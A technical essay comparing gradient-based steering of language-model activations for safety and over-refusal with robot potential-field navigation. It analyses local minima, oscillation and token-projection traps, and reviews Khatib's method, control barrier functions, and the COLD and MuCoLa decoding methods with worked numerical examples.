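# Local minima and trapping when gradients steer AI outputs toward safety

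## How gradient steering resembles a robot's potential field

Gradient steering changes what a language model writes while it runs, without retraining it. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Inside the model, long lists of numbers represent the text so far. A second, much smaller program learns to score these lists by how safe or good the resulting text tends to be. Gradient steering computes the direction in which the score improves fastest and shifts the numbers that way before the model picks its next word. Researchers have tried it against jailbreaks (prompts built to obtain harmful output) and over-refusal (declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones).

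Roboticists have guided machines by much the same rule since the 1980s. In *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, Khatib (1986) treated a robot arm's target position as attracting the arm and obstacles as repelling it, and used the sum of these forces to move the arm. The method is fast and simple, but it has well-known faults. A robot can stop short of its goal, swing back and forth, or fail to reach a goal close to an obstacle. Whether gradient steering of a language model has the same faults depends on how closely the two methods match.

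### Tokens, embeddings and activations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens and computes a new vector for every token. This new vector is the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. The activation at the last token of a prompt therefore carries information about the whole prompt.

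To choose the next token, the model multiplies the final activation h by a matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one: p = softmax(Wh). The model draws a token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of these one-token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it.

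Activation steering changes activations at one or more layers during this loop, without changing the model's weights. It is gradient steering when the direction of the change is the gradient of a score, computed at the current activation or embedding.

### Gradients, steps and critical points

The gradient of a function at a point is the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. A gradient step moves the point a short distance along the gradient to raise the function's value, or against it to lower the value. For a function of one variable, the gradient is the slope.

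The function U(x) = x⁴/4 − x³/3 − x² has slope (x + 1) · x · (x − 2), so its critical points, where the slope is zero, are −1, 0 and 2. U is about −0.42 at −1, 0 at 0, and about −2.67 at 2, so the lowest point overall is x = 2. Suppose gradient descent uses a step size of 0.2. At x = 0.5 the slope is −1.125, so the first step leads to 0.725, and further steps approach 2. At x = −0.5 the slope is 0.625, so the first step leads to −0.625, the next to about −0.75, and the point settles at −1. The slope there is zero, so no further step moves it, although U is much lower three units away. The rule uses only the slope at the current point, which gives no information about the lower minimum beyond the hump at x = 0.

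The point −1 is a local minimum, lower than everything around it but not the lowest point overall. The point 0 is a maximum. A descent starting exactly there would not move either, though the smallest nudge would set it moving. Functions of two or more variables can also have saddle points, which are critical points where the function rises in some directions and falls in others, as at the top of a mountain pass.

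A potential, or energy, is a function that is low at desired states and high at undesired ones, so moving downhill should lead to the desired ones. Trapping means stopping at or circling a state that is not the goal and does not satisfy the safety condition or the task.

### The common form and the correspondence

Both fields use one update:

new state = old state − step size × gradient of the potential at the old state

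*Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (Singletary, Klingebiel et al., 2020) sets the velocity of a robot in the plane to minus the gradient of a potential. One part of the potential draws the robot to its goal, and the other rises steeply near obstacles. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (Jiang, Ou et al., 2025) changes a language model's activation h to h′ = h − η∇E(h), where E is a learned energy and η is the step size. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks et al., 2025) uses the same formula, but replaces E with a loss computed from a classifier of tones and debating styles. Some methods instead learn a score that is high at good states and add its gradient, which is equivalent because minus the score is a potential.

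| Robot in a potential field | Language model under gradient steering |
|---|---|
| Position | Activation at a chosen layer (or the embeddings of a text) |
| Obstacle | Region of activations that lead to unsafe output |
| Goal position | A useful and safe answer |
| Map from sensors or known geometry | Classifier or value function learned from labelled examples |
| Force or velocity command | Vector added to the activation |
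| Path | Successive activations as the text grows |

A value function here is a learned estimate of how safe or good the final outcome will be from the current state.

Researchers in both fields have drawn parallels of this kind. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) points out that control engineers and people who steer language models both try to bring a trajectory to a desired outcome, and both rely on optimisation and feedback. Some recent work uses attraction and repulsion literally. *Steering Fields* (2026), a method for image generators, has one coefficient for the pull toward a wanted concept and another for the push away from an unwanted one, with "clothed" and "nude" as its safety example. In language models, the closest relative of Khatib's field is probably the method in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues,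 2026). It stores activations from examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. The wanted examples pull on the current activation and the unwanted ones push it away, and the influence of each fades with distance.

### Linear and nonlinear scores

Many activation steering methods add the same vector every time. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) gives the conventional form as h′ = h + λd, where λ is a strength and d is a fixed direction. Commonly, d is the average activation with the target behaviour present minus the average with it absent. Im and Li compare this method with others that take d from the weights of a classifier or from a principal component, the direction in which the examples vary most.

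Any such fixed direction is the gradient of a linear score. *ODESTEER* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats the addition as one step along the path of a differential equation and shows this for two common recipes. A logistic classifier scores an activation a as θ·a plus a constant, and the gradient of that score is θ at every a. The difference between the averages of the good and bad activations is also a gradient, if one assumes that both groups form round Gaussian clouds of the same width. The score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, which is linear because the squared terms cancel.

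A linear score with a nonzero direction is a tilted plane with no critical points, so fixed-direction steering cannot get trapped as in the numerical example. The plane also has no lowest point, so the score does not determine how far to steer, and λ has to be tuned. The absence of traps in the score does not guarantee their absence in the text, because the shifted activation still passes through later layers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the result as a nonlinear function of the shifted activation, which a straight line approximates only locally.

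A nonlinear score has a gradient that changes with the activation, and it can have critical points, though some nonlinear scores, such as the exponential of a linear score, have none. Kernelized steering scores an activation by its average similarity to the wanted examples minus its average similarity to the unwanted ones. If similarity is the dot product, the score is linear, so its gradient is constant and the method reduces exactly to the difference of averages. If similarity is a Gaussian bump of width σ around each example, the pull of an example at y on an activation at x is proportional to (y − x) times a weight that shrinks with distance.

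When an activation lies exactly halfway between two wanted examples, with nothing else nearby, their pulls cancel. If the examples are more than 2σ apart, the midpoint is a saddle. A small shift toward either example grows and carries the activation away, while a shift exactly at right angles to the line between them dies out. If the examples are closer together, the midpoint is the peak of the score and the activation settles there. Abdullaev and colleagues note that their algorithm terminates wherever the gradient is zero. They rightly do not regard every such stopping point as a fault, because separate clusters of good examples give separate peaks, and the method is meant to send each activation to its nearest cluster. A local optimum of the score is a trap only if the resulting text is bad. They also usually take a single step per activation, so they prove that stopping is possible but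 do not show that it happens often.

### Three places where steering can get stuck

Gradient steering most closely resembles a robot moving through its potential field when it takes repeated steps on one token's activation. Oozeer and colleagues run such a loop, with a step size that shrinks at each pass. With small steps, more passes improved the steering smoothly, but with large steps, several passes could degrade the text. This shows that step size matters but gives little evidence about local minima, because a loop of a few steps may end long before it converges. Methods that take one step per token, as Jiang and colleagues do, can hardly get trapped within a single token's activation unless it starts at or very near a critical point.

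Steering can also get trapped over a sequence of tokens, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. A vector added at one position directly changes the probabilities there and indirectly changes the text the model later has to continue. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects mathematically. Suppose a response has already opened with an apology, which makes a refusal the likely continuation. Steering may push against the refusal at each new token without overcoming it. Each gradient step can then lower the energy while the response as a whole remains a refusal. This possibility follows from how models generate text; the paper derives the mechanism but does not measure trapping.

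The remaining place is the conversion of a continuous vector into a word, which has no close counterpart in Khatib's arm. Suppose two candidate tokens have logits 2.0 and 1.5, and steering raises the lower one to 1.8. Between these two, its probability goes from about 38% to 45%, but a model that always takes the most probable token still writes the same word. Entesari and colleagues show that some directions don't change even the probabilities, because a vector that raises all logits by the same amount leaves softmax unchanged, however long the vector is. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a related experimental result. Steering had no effect where a concept was present in the activations but not aligned with the projection that produces the logits, and it worked only at late layers (layer 22 in a Gemma model, layer 13 in an OLMo model). The problem takes another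 form in methods that search over embeddings, since a point between the embeddings of two words is not a word.

### Where the analogy is weak

Khatib's robots moved in two or three dimensions, or in as many as the arm had joints, while the activations that *Pref-CTRL* (2026) edits have 4,096 dimensions. A grid with ten points along each axis has a hundred points in the plane and 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ in that space, so nobody can map the whole landscape to find its local minima. Picturing it as valleys and walls may mislead in either direction, because extra dimensions offer more ways around an obstacle but also contain more regions far from any training example.

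The obstacles are also defined differently. Khatib built them from ellipsoids, cylinders and cones with known equations, and used a camera to follow moving ones. Steering methods learn theirs from coarsely labelled text. Jiang and colleagues sort responses by whether they contain phrases such as "I'm sorry", then apply each response's label to the activation at every token. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) likewise marks every token's activation in an unsafe response as unsafe, even at harmless words, and its guarantees hold only if the learned boundary is correct. An activation can therefore reach the true minimum of the energy and still yield a harmful sentence. Judged by the output alone, this failure looks the same as trapping, but more steps or a better optimiser will not fix it.

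Gradient steering often has no explicit goal point. Khatib's potential is zero at one known position, whereas Tran and colleagues define only a safe set. They use a learned barrier function b that is positive inside the set and negative outside, and they accept any activation h with b(h) ≥ 0. Their method accounts for usefulness only by preferring small corrections. In robotics, repulsion from an obstacle can push the robot off a nearby goal, and this failure needs an equivalent in steering before anyone can look for it. The natural candidate is a harmless request about a dangerous subject, where the useful answer lies close to the unsafe region and the correction pushes the model past it.

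Finally, a robot's next position is its last position plus a movement, whereas a language model computes a new activation at every token from all the text so far. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) observes that most work combining control theory with language models treats the models as systems that move in discrete jumps. Tran and colleagues handle these jumps by treating the difference between two successive activations as a local velocity, which they use for one correction and not to predict the path. Because the activation is recomputed at each token, one that is stuck in a local minimum may land outside it at the next token or back in it. Trapping is also harder to notice in a language model, which keeps writing, than in a robot, which visibly stops.

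## Khatib's potential field: how a robot gets stuck

Before Khatib's paper, robot programmers mostly treated collision avoidance as a planning problem. A program worked out a complete collision-free path, and a low-level controller then followed it. Khatib estimated that this kind of planning was several orders of magnitude slower than a typical robot's response. He moved avoidance into the controller, which ran 225 times a second in his implementation. The controller could react that fast because it computed only the forces at the robot's current position, and this restriction also causes most of the method's faults.

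### The two forces

The attractive potential is quadratic in the distance to the goal:

U_att(x) = ½ k |x − x_goal|²

Here k is a constant, the gain. The resulting force acts like a spring, pulling toward the goal in proportion to the distance. The repulsive potential depends on ρ, the shortest distance to the obstacle, and on ρ₀, the range of the repulsion:

U_rep(x) = ½ η (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² if ρ ≤ ρ₀, and 0 if ρ > ρ₀

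The repulsive force points away from the nearest part of the obstacle and has strength η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)/ρ², where η is a second gain, unrelated to step size. The force is zero at the edge of the range and grows without limit toward the surface. With η = 1 and ρ₀ = 2, it is 0.5 at a distance of 1, 6 at a distance of 0.5, and 950 at a distance of 0.1. Khatib based ρ₀ on the arm's speed and braking ability. For several obstacles he added up the forces, and he could apply them to several points along the arm.

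A graded repulsion can teach a robot to keep its distance from an obstacle, whereas a plain collision penalty is flat everywhere outside the obstacle, so its gradient there gives no information about clearance. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars that it could not observe. When only collisions were penalized, the arm learned to pass within 9.6 mm of the pillars, and its success rate fell below 10% at the largest pillar radius tested. When Hao added a penalty that rose gradually near the pillars, the clearance grew to 47.9 mm and the success rate stayed above 88% at every radius, though the path was about 19% longer.

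Khatib acknowledged that in a cluttered environment the combined field can have local minima, where the robot comes to a stable rest before reaching its goal. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, listed four failures: the robot can get trapped, fail to pass between closely spaced obstacles, oscillate near obstacles, or oscillate in narrow passages. Ge and Cui (2000), in *New potential functions for mobile robot path planning*, described another failure, in which an obstacle near the goal keeps the robot from reaching it.

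### One obstacle in the way

Set both gains to 1 and ρ₀ to 2. Put the goal at 0, an obstacle at 2, and the robot at 5, all on one line. Between 5 and 4 only the attraction acts. Closer in, the repulsion grows while the attraction weakens, and they balance where

x = (1/(x − 2) − 1/2) / (x − 2)²

The solution is x ≈ 2.64. Each force has a strength of about 2.64 there, and the robot stops with the obstacle still between it and the goal.

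Whether the robot stays there depends on what happens when it drifts off the line. Suppose the obstacle is a single point and the robot moves sideways by a small distance y. The attraction pulls it back with a force of about y, but the repulsion now has a sideways component of about 2.64y/0.64, or 4.1y, so a net force of about 3.1y pushes the robot farther from the line. The potential therefore curves downward across the line, with a curvature (second derivative) of about −3.1. Along the line it curves upward, with a curvature of about 15, so the stopping point is a saddle.

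If the obstacle is a wide flat wall at right angles to the line instead of a point, the repulsion points straight out of the wall wherever the robot stands in front of it, so moving sideways creates no sideways push. The attraction still pulls the robot back toward the line with force y, so the sideways curvature is +1 and 2.64 is a true local minimum. A robot that starts anywhere in a broad region in front of the wall will end up there.

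The same calculation works for curved obstacles. If the obstacle's face has radius of curvature R at the point nearest the robot, the sideways curvature is negative when R is less than 2, the distance from that face to the goal, and positive when R is greater. So the stop is a minimum if the face is flatter than a circle centered on the goal and passing through the same point. A round obstacle that does not cover the goal always gives a saddle, whatever its size. Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016) reached a similar conclusion for a related family of potentials in *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*. Those potentials work if the attraction curves about equally in all directions and the obstacles are not too flat, or if the goal is not close to an obstacle's edge.

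### Why noise cures a saddle and may not cure a minimum

At a saddle, any sideways error grows. With a step size of 0.05, an error of 0.001 near the point obstacle grows about 16% per step and reaches 0.1 after about 32 steps. The robot then slides around the obstacle and on to the goal. Real sensors and motors constantly introduce errors this large, so a saddle usually only delays a robot. But in a noiseless simulation that starts exactly on the line, the robot can stay at the saddle forever.

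At a local minimum, the forces push the robot back after any small displacement. To escape, the robot needs noise to push it uphill until it passes the end of the wall, and a wider wall makes that climb higher. If the wall reaches 1 unit to each side of the line, the lowest path around it rises 0.65 above the minimum. If it reaches 3 units, the climb is 5.45. For weak random kicks, the average wait is roughly proportional to e^(B/T), where B is the height of the climb and T measures the strength of the kicks. At T = 0.5, the robot stays trapped behind the wider wall about 15,000 times as long. Stronger kicks shorten the wait, but they also make the robot move erratically near obstacles and at the goal.

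A steady sideways push has a similar limit. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues, 2026) includes a small force at right angles to both the attraction and the repulsion to reduce the risk of local minima. A tiny push is enough to start the slide beside a point obstacle, but in front of the flat wall, a fixed push of 0.2 along the wall would move the resting point by 0.2, where the attraction balances the push.

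A controller that tries random movements can still get stuck if it ranks them by the wrong cost. *Towards Local Minima-free Robotic Navigation* (2024) treats local minima as unavoidable for such a controller under the usual cost, which is squared distance to the goal plus a penalty for obstacles. Once the robot detects a minimum, the paper's method replaces the squared distance with the plain distance to the goal minus α times the distance from the detected minimum, where α is between 0 and 1. The obstacle penalty stays. In the wall example with α = 0.9, a robot sliding along the wall's face would be pushed outward until it was about 4.1 units from the line. If the wall extended further than that, the robot could get stuck again.

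### Traps and doorways

Koren and Borenstein used a 125 kg robot called CARMEL and a variant of the potential field in which the attraction has constant strength. The robot keeps a grid map of its surroundings, and each cell repels the robot in proportion to the certainty that the cell is occupied, divided by the squared distance between them. For these runs, they switched off the sonar and entered the obstacles into the map by hand so that they could repeat each run exactly.

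Their standard example of a trap is a dead end, such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle. The robot drives in toward a goal beyond the closed end, and any way out leads away from the goal at first. They tried recovery rules, but these were likely to give roundabout paths, so they turned to a separate planner that computed a new route whenever the robot detected a trap.

An open doorway can stop a robot. Koren and Borenstein explain that the repulsions from the two sides of the door frame add up to a force pointing straight back from the opening. The formulas from the worked example give the same result when two point-like posts, each half a unit to one side of the line, replace the single obstacle at 2. A point-sized robot could fit between the posts, but it stops at about 2.51. The potential curves upward in both directions there, so the stopping point is a true minimum, although either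 post alone would give only a saddle. Widening the gap between the posts from 1 unit to 1.2 lets the robot through.

Checking obstacles one at a time can't rule out traps, because repulsions that are harmless separately can combine to block a gap between obstacles. The same could happen when several learned penalties act on one activation.

Traps are still the usual objection to potential fields. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) calls the method simple and effective for smooth reactive movement but still prone to local minima in cluttered or crowded places. Several recent methods change the potential after finding a trap or as the task goes on. *The Bulldozer Technique* (2025) divides the map into blocks and fills in the traps before the robot sets off. In one example, it gives the block at the bottom of a U-shaped trap a potential of 1000 and the surrounding blocks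 decreasing values, which creates a ramp leading out. AICON, described in *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), keeps recomposing the potential while the robot acts, so it doesn't need a single fixed potential that is free of false minima.

Other methods use the potential field for only part of the task. In *Real-Time Adaptive Motion Planning*, Teshome, Behzad and colleagues (2025) use a learned model to generate whole trajectories by gradually removing noise from random ones. They add repulsion only in the last stages, to push a nearly finished trajectory away from obstacles. Khatib had recommended a similar division, with a planner choosing intermediate goals and the potential field handling the movement between them.

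### Oscillation

A robot can also fail to settle at a point where the forces balance. Near such a point, the force is roughly the curvature c times the robot's error e, directed back toward the point, so a gradient step of size s changes the error from e to (1 − sc)e. At 2.64, the curvature along the line is about 15. Below a step size of about 0.065 (1/c), the error shrinks smoothly. Between 0.065 and 0.13, the robot overshoots at every step, but by less each time. Above about 0.13 (2/c), the overshoot grows.

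With a step size of 0.14, the robot that starts at 5 ends up alternating between about 2.57 and 2.74. Much larger steps are worse because the repulsion is so steep near the obstacle. With a step size of 0.5, the robot goes from 5 to 2.5, back to 4.25, and then to 2.125, where a repulsive force of 480 pushes it to 241. With a step size of 0.7, the first step takes it from 5 to 1.5, on the far side of the obstacle, which for a physical robot would mean a collision. An activation, however, can jump across an unsafe region without harm, because the model computes nothing from the points in between.

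Physical robots move continuously, but their delays have much the same effect as large steps. Koren and Borenstein combined the equations for CARMEL's steering with those for the field and found that travel alongside an obstacle is stable only if

N · V · (τ + T) < 1

N is how sharply the commanded direction turns with distance from the obstacle, V is the robot's speed, τ is the steering motor's lag, and T is the time between control updates. At CARMEL's top speed of 0.8 m/s, with τ = 0.3 s and T = 0.065 s, the robot covers about 29 cm during the combined delay. If the commanded direction turns by more than one radian (57 degrees) over that distance, the robot starts to swing. In one run, CARMEL drove steadily along a wall until a break in it set off growing oscillations.

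In a corridor the robot feels both walls at once, so the total force changes twice as fast with position. If each wall is a distance L from the middle, Koren and Borenstein's condition for their inverse-square repulsion becomes

L³ > 4 · W² · V · (T + τ) · f

where W is the robot's width and f is the ratio of the repulsive gain to the attractive one. With f = 0.8, their measured average, and a width of 0.8 m, L has to be more than about 0.84 m, so the corridor must be roughly 1.7 m wide. In their experiment a section of wall jutted into the corridor. In a wide corridor CARMEL adjusted its path smoothly, while in a narrow one it began to oscillate and eventually crashed.

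The condition also explains why the problem had shown up so little in simulations and on slow robots. Halving the speed halves the right-hand side, and a simulation without motor lag or sampling delay leaves out most of the problem. Koren and Borenstein replaced potential fields with the vector field histogram, which measures how crowded each direction is and steers toward an open one. It moved the same robot smoothly with the same sampling time.

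### A goal too close to an obstacle

If the obstacle in the worked example instead sits at −0.5, just behind the goal, and the robot approaches from the other side, nothing blocks its path. At the goal, however, the attraction is zero, while the obstacle is only 0.5 away and repels the robot with a force of 6. The robot stops short of the goal, at 0.5, where attraction and repulsion are both 0.5.

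This point is a minimum even if the obstacle is a single point. It is also the lowest point in the whole landscape, with a potential of 0.25 compared with 1.125 at the goal. Neither noise nor a better optimiser helps, because the robot has already minimised the potential. Northwestern University's *10.6. Virtual Potential Fields* shows both kinds of failure in one landscape, using an example from the textbook *Modern Robotics*. The obstacles have pushed the lowest point away from the goal, and a separate local minimum traps one of two simulated robots.

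*Smooth Path Planning with Subharmonic Artificial Potential Field* (2024) attributes the problem mainly to weak attraction near the goal. Strengthening the attraction helps only partly. If k is ten times as large, the robot in this example stops at about 0.19 and also presses harder toward any obstacle in its way.

Ge and Cui changed the repulsion instead, by making it depend on the distance to the goal. The form that later papers use multiplies the repulsive potential by a power of that distance, d:

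U_rep = ½ η (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² · dⁿ

At the goal d is zero, so the repulsive potential vanishes and the goal becomes the global minimum. *RG-SAPF*, a scheme for groups of underwater vehicles, shows that the gradient now has two parts. One pushes away from the obstacle as before, and the other pulls toward the goal. With n = 2 in the example, each part has a strength of 0.125 at the old stopping point. They cancel, so the ordinary attraction of 0.5 moves the robot on to the goal.

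*Improved Artificial Potential Field Algorithm Assisted by Multisource Data* allows any n above zero, but values of 1 or less cause problems near the goal because the part of the force that pulls toward it is proportional to dⁿ⁻¹. When n = 1, this pull stays constant all the way to the goal, so a robot moving in finite steps overshoots. When n is below 1, the pull grows without limit as the robot approaches. *Planning and Tracking Control of Full Drive-by-Wire Electric Vehicles in Unstructured Scenario* (2023) uses n = 2, for which both the repulsion and the attraction fade to zero at the goal.

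The repair makes the goal the lowest minimum, but not necessarily the only one. In the first example, with the obstacle at 2, the robot now stops at about 3.06 instead of 2.64, because the factor d² strengthens the repulsion wherever the robot is more than one unit from the goal. If the obstacle is a flat wall, the new stopping point is still a local minimum. The repair also requires a known goal position, which gradient steering of a language model often lacks.

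### One field, three outcomes

Singletary and colleagues simulated a point robot travelling from (0, 0) to (3, 5) past obstacles at (1, 2) and (2.5, 3). It had to stay at least 0.5 m from each obstacle. They set the attractive and repulsive gains to 1 and varied only the range of the repulsion, ρ₀, between runs. The table also gives the curvature of the repulsion just inside its range, which is 1/ρ₀⁴ at this gain.

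| Range ρ₀ | Outcome | Curvature just inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reached the goal | 1 |
| 0.5 | Stuck in a local minimum | 16 |
| 0.25 | Reached the goal | 256 |
| 0.1 | Oscillated | 10,000 |

Singletary and colleagues attribute the oscillation to the interaction of attraction and repulsion. The simulation's time step probably matters too, because a point that follows a gradient in continuous time always loses potential and so can't oscillate. At a curvature of 10,000, the step has to be below about 0.0002 for the point to settle. The trap at a range of 0.5 is harder to explain. The gap between the two forbidden circles is about 0.8 m wide, so the repulsions overlap there at a range of 0.5 but not at 0.25. But they overlap even more at a range of 1, and that run succeeded. Neither a shorter nor a longer range is consistently safer here, so someone tuning the field would have to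 find a good value by trial.

The comparison of interest to Singletary and colleagues was with control barrier functions (CBFs). A CBF is a barrier function like the one that Tran and colleagues learn for activations, but here h is simply the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.5. At each moment the controller takes the velocity v that would lead straight to the goal and changes it as little as possible, so that

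∇h · v ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, so the condition limits the robot's approach speed in proportion to its remaining clearance from the obstacle. If the desired velocity already meets the condition, the controller does not change it. Khatib's repulsion acts everywhere within its range, even on a robot that is already moving away. In the same two-obstacle scene, the CBF controller reached the goal without oscillating at every value of α tested.

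Singletary and colleagues proved that the repulsive part of a potential field can be turned into a CBF by setting h = 1/(1 + U_rep) − δ, where δ is a small positive constant. The attractive part then supplies the desired velocity, and the repulsive part only limits it. In their example, this reduced the oscillation and let the robot pass closer to the obstacles, although the repulsive potential was unchanged.

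CBFs also have to suit the robot, because their safety guarantee assumes that it moves as commanded. When the simulated robot responded to velocity commands with a delay, the potential field kept it safe at ranges of 1 and 2 but made it oscillate strongly. At a range of 0.5, the robot stopped oscillating but broke the safety limit. The CBF controller was safe at α = 0.5 and 1 but not at α = 2.

The last comparison used a quadrotor, first in a detailed simulation and then in flight. It had to fly to a point 5 m ahead past two offset obstacles, past one obstacle that blocked half its path, through doorways 1 m and 0.7 m wide, and toward a wall too large to get around. Singletary and colleagues tuned a more modern potential field for the simulated drone and left the CBF at α = 1. Under the potential field, the simulated drone oscillated only at the narrower doorway and the wall, where it could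 not reach the goal. In flight it oscillated much more and failed at the narrower doorway, a failure that Koren and Borenstein had described almost thirty years earlier. The CBF controller got the drone through, although keeping 0.3 m from each side left a strip only 10 cm wide to fly in. At the wall, the CBF prevented a collision, but the drone stopped before reaching its goal because a barrier can also create resting points.

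## COLD and MuCoLa: gradient search over word embeddings

Two methods from 2022 applied gradient steps to a whole passage of text at once, instead of steering a model as it wrote each word. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced COLD, and *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa. Both date from the time of GPT-2, and faster and more effective methods have since overtaken them. But they resemble Khatib's robot more closely than most later steering methods do, because they take hundreds or thousands of steps down an explicit energy function, which is long enough to get stuck.

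### One energy for a whole passage

A model that writes from left to right can't revise an early word that turns out badly. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, explains that an energy function can score a whole passage at once but is hard to sample text from. Turning energies into probabilities requires a sum over every possible passage, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ passages of 20 tokens. COLD and MuCoLa need only the gradient of the energy, which does not depend on that sum.

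COLD's energy is a weighted sum:

E(y) = −(λ₁f₁(y) + λ₂f₂(y) + …)

Each score f rises as the passage y better meets one requirement. One score measures fluency, and another could measure low toxicity. The user fixes the weights λ in advance, and has to find values that enforce the constraint without ruining the prose. Qin and colleagues tested COLD on filling in the middle of a story, rewriting a story's ending and writing sentences with required words. They did not test it on toxicity, though later researchers did.

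MuCoLa sets a limit for each requirement instead. For toxicity, its energy is essentially

E(y) = −log P(y) + λ · (toxicity(y) − 0.01)

P(y) is the probability the language model assigns to the passage, and toxicity(y) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the passage is toxic. The multiplier λ starts at zero, grows while the toxicity is above 0.01, and shrinks toward zero once it is below. COLD's fixed weights apply at every step, like Khatib's repulsion within its range. MuCoLa's limit works more like a control barrier function, which doesn't alter a robot's motion while the robot is safe. However, MuCoLa's intermediate passages can exceed the limit.

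### From words to vectors and back

Gradient steps require continuous variables, so COLD represents each position in the passage by a soft token, a list of logits with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose "kind" has a logit of 1, "rude" has a logit of 0, and all other tokens have logits low enough to ignore. Softmax turns these into weights of 73% and 27%, and COLD feeds the model the weighted average of the two embeddings.

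After the last step, COLD turns the soft tokens into text. At each position, it takes the language model's k most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest logit in the soft sequence. Qin and colleagues added this filter because taking the highest logit everywhere could give clumsy text, even with a fluency term in the energy.

MuCoLa stores one embedding per position, which takes far less memory than storing a logit for every word. After every step, it projects each vector onto the nearest word embedding, so the next step starts from actual words.

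### What the noise is for

MuCoLa's update is a form of Langevin dynamics, a method from physics that combines gradient descent with random motion:

new e = Proj(e − η∇E(e) + √(2ηβ) · z)

- e is the list of current embeddings.
- −η∇E(e) is the ordinary gradient step, with step size η.
- √(2ηβ) · z is a random kick. Each entry of z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and β sets the strength of the kicks.
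- Proj replaces each resulting vector with the nearest real embedding.

COLD's update has the same gradient and noise terms but no projection.

On a smooth energy, without projection and with small enough steps, this process visits each point with a frequency proportional to e^(−E/β), so it favours low-energy points but does not stay at any one of them. Kumar and colleagues expected the noise to carry the search out of local minima and to produce different texts on different runs, whereas plain descent from one starting point always gives the same text.

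Both methods start with strong noise and then reduce it. MuCoLa lowers its noise parameter β from 5 to 0.05 over the first 100 steps and holds it there for up to 150 more. COLD typically runs for 2,000 steps and lowers its noise level from 1 to 0.01 in stages. The expected time to escape a local minimum grows exponentially as the noise weakens, so most escapes have to happen early.

### MuCoLa's detoxification results

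Kumar and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on about 320,000 human-labelled comments, half of them toxic, and gave it the same embeddings as GPT-2 Large. They then generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts that can lead GPT-2 to write toxic text. They scored the results with a separate tool, Perspective API.

Without steering, 52.0% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. MuCoLa reduced this to 8.8%, compared with 11.8% for DExperts, a method that adjusts each word's probability using two extra language models. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to another language model, rose from 25.5 to 29.9 under MuCoLa and to 38.2 under DExperts. Human judges found little difference in toxicity between the two methods. MuCoLa took 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation.

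These figures show that the search usually works, but not how often it gets trapped. The classifier in the energy was about 93% accurate on test comments, so Perspective API can still rate a passage toxic when it meets the limit in the energy. A test of different starting points gives some indirect evidence about trapping. On 100 prompts, MuCoLa produced toxic text for 9.4% when it started from random words, 9.4% from zeros and 11.5% from GPT-2's own most likely text. If traps near the starting point decided most outcomes, these rates would probably differ more.

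### Steps too short to change a word

Projection can trap a search even where the energy has no local minimum. Suppose there are only two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and the energy is E(x) = (x − 0.6)². Token 1 is better because its energy is 0.16, while token 0 has an energy of 0.36. At 0 the slope is −1.2, so with a step size of 0.1 and no noise, the search moves to 0.12. Projection returns any move shorter than 0.5 to token 0, so every step repeats the first and the search never leaves token 0, even though the energy falls steadily from 0 to 0.6. Without projection, the small moves would add up, and the ninth would carry the point past 0.5.

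The same happens with real embeddings. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) divides the space into Voronoi cells, each containing the points closer to one embedding than to any other. Projection moves every point in a cell to that cell's embedding. To get from token a to token b, a move has to cover more than half the distance between them in b's direction, however far it goes in other directions.

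A larger step size helps only within limits. In the example, the search leaves token 0 if the step size is above about 0.42. At token 1 the slope is 0.8, so the search stays there only if the step size is below 0.625. Above that value it jumps back and forth between the two tokens forever.

Noise also frees the search, but it does not reliably move it to the better token. At a step size of 0.1 and MuCoLa's starting value of β = 5, the noise added at each step has a standard deviation of 1. The search then leaves token 0 on 35% of steps and token 1 on 34%. At the final value of β = 0.05, it leaves token 0 about once in 14,000 steps. Under MuCoLa's full noise schedule, with the step size held at 0.1, it ends at the better token only about 60% of the time. The result depends mostly on chance because the gradient moves the point so little compared with the gap between tokens.

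A step size can be too small to change any word, so Kumar and colleagues built a check for this into MuCoLa. When the passage stops changing and meets its limits, MuCoLa gradually raises the step size over 40 steps. It accepts the passage if no word changes and continues the search otherwise. When the passage stops changing but still breaks a limit, MuCoLa raises λ at every step until the passage changes. Raising λ makes the energy steeper, much as some robot planners reshape the potential after they detect a trap.

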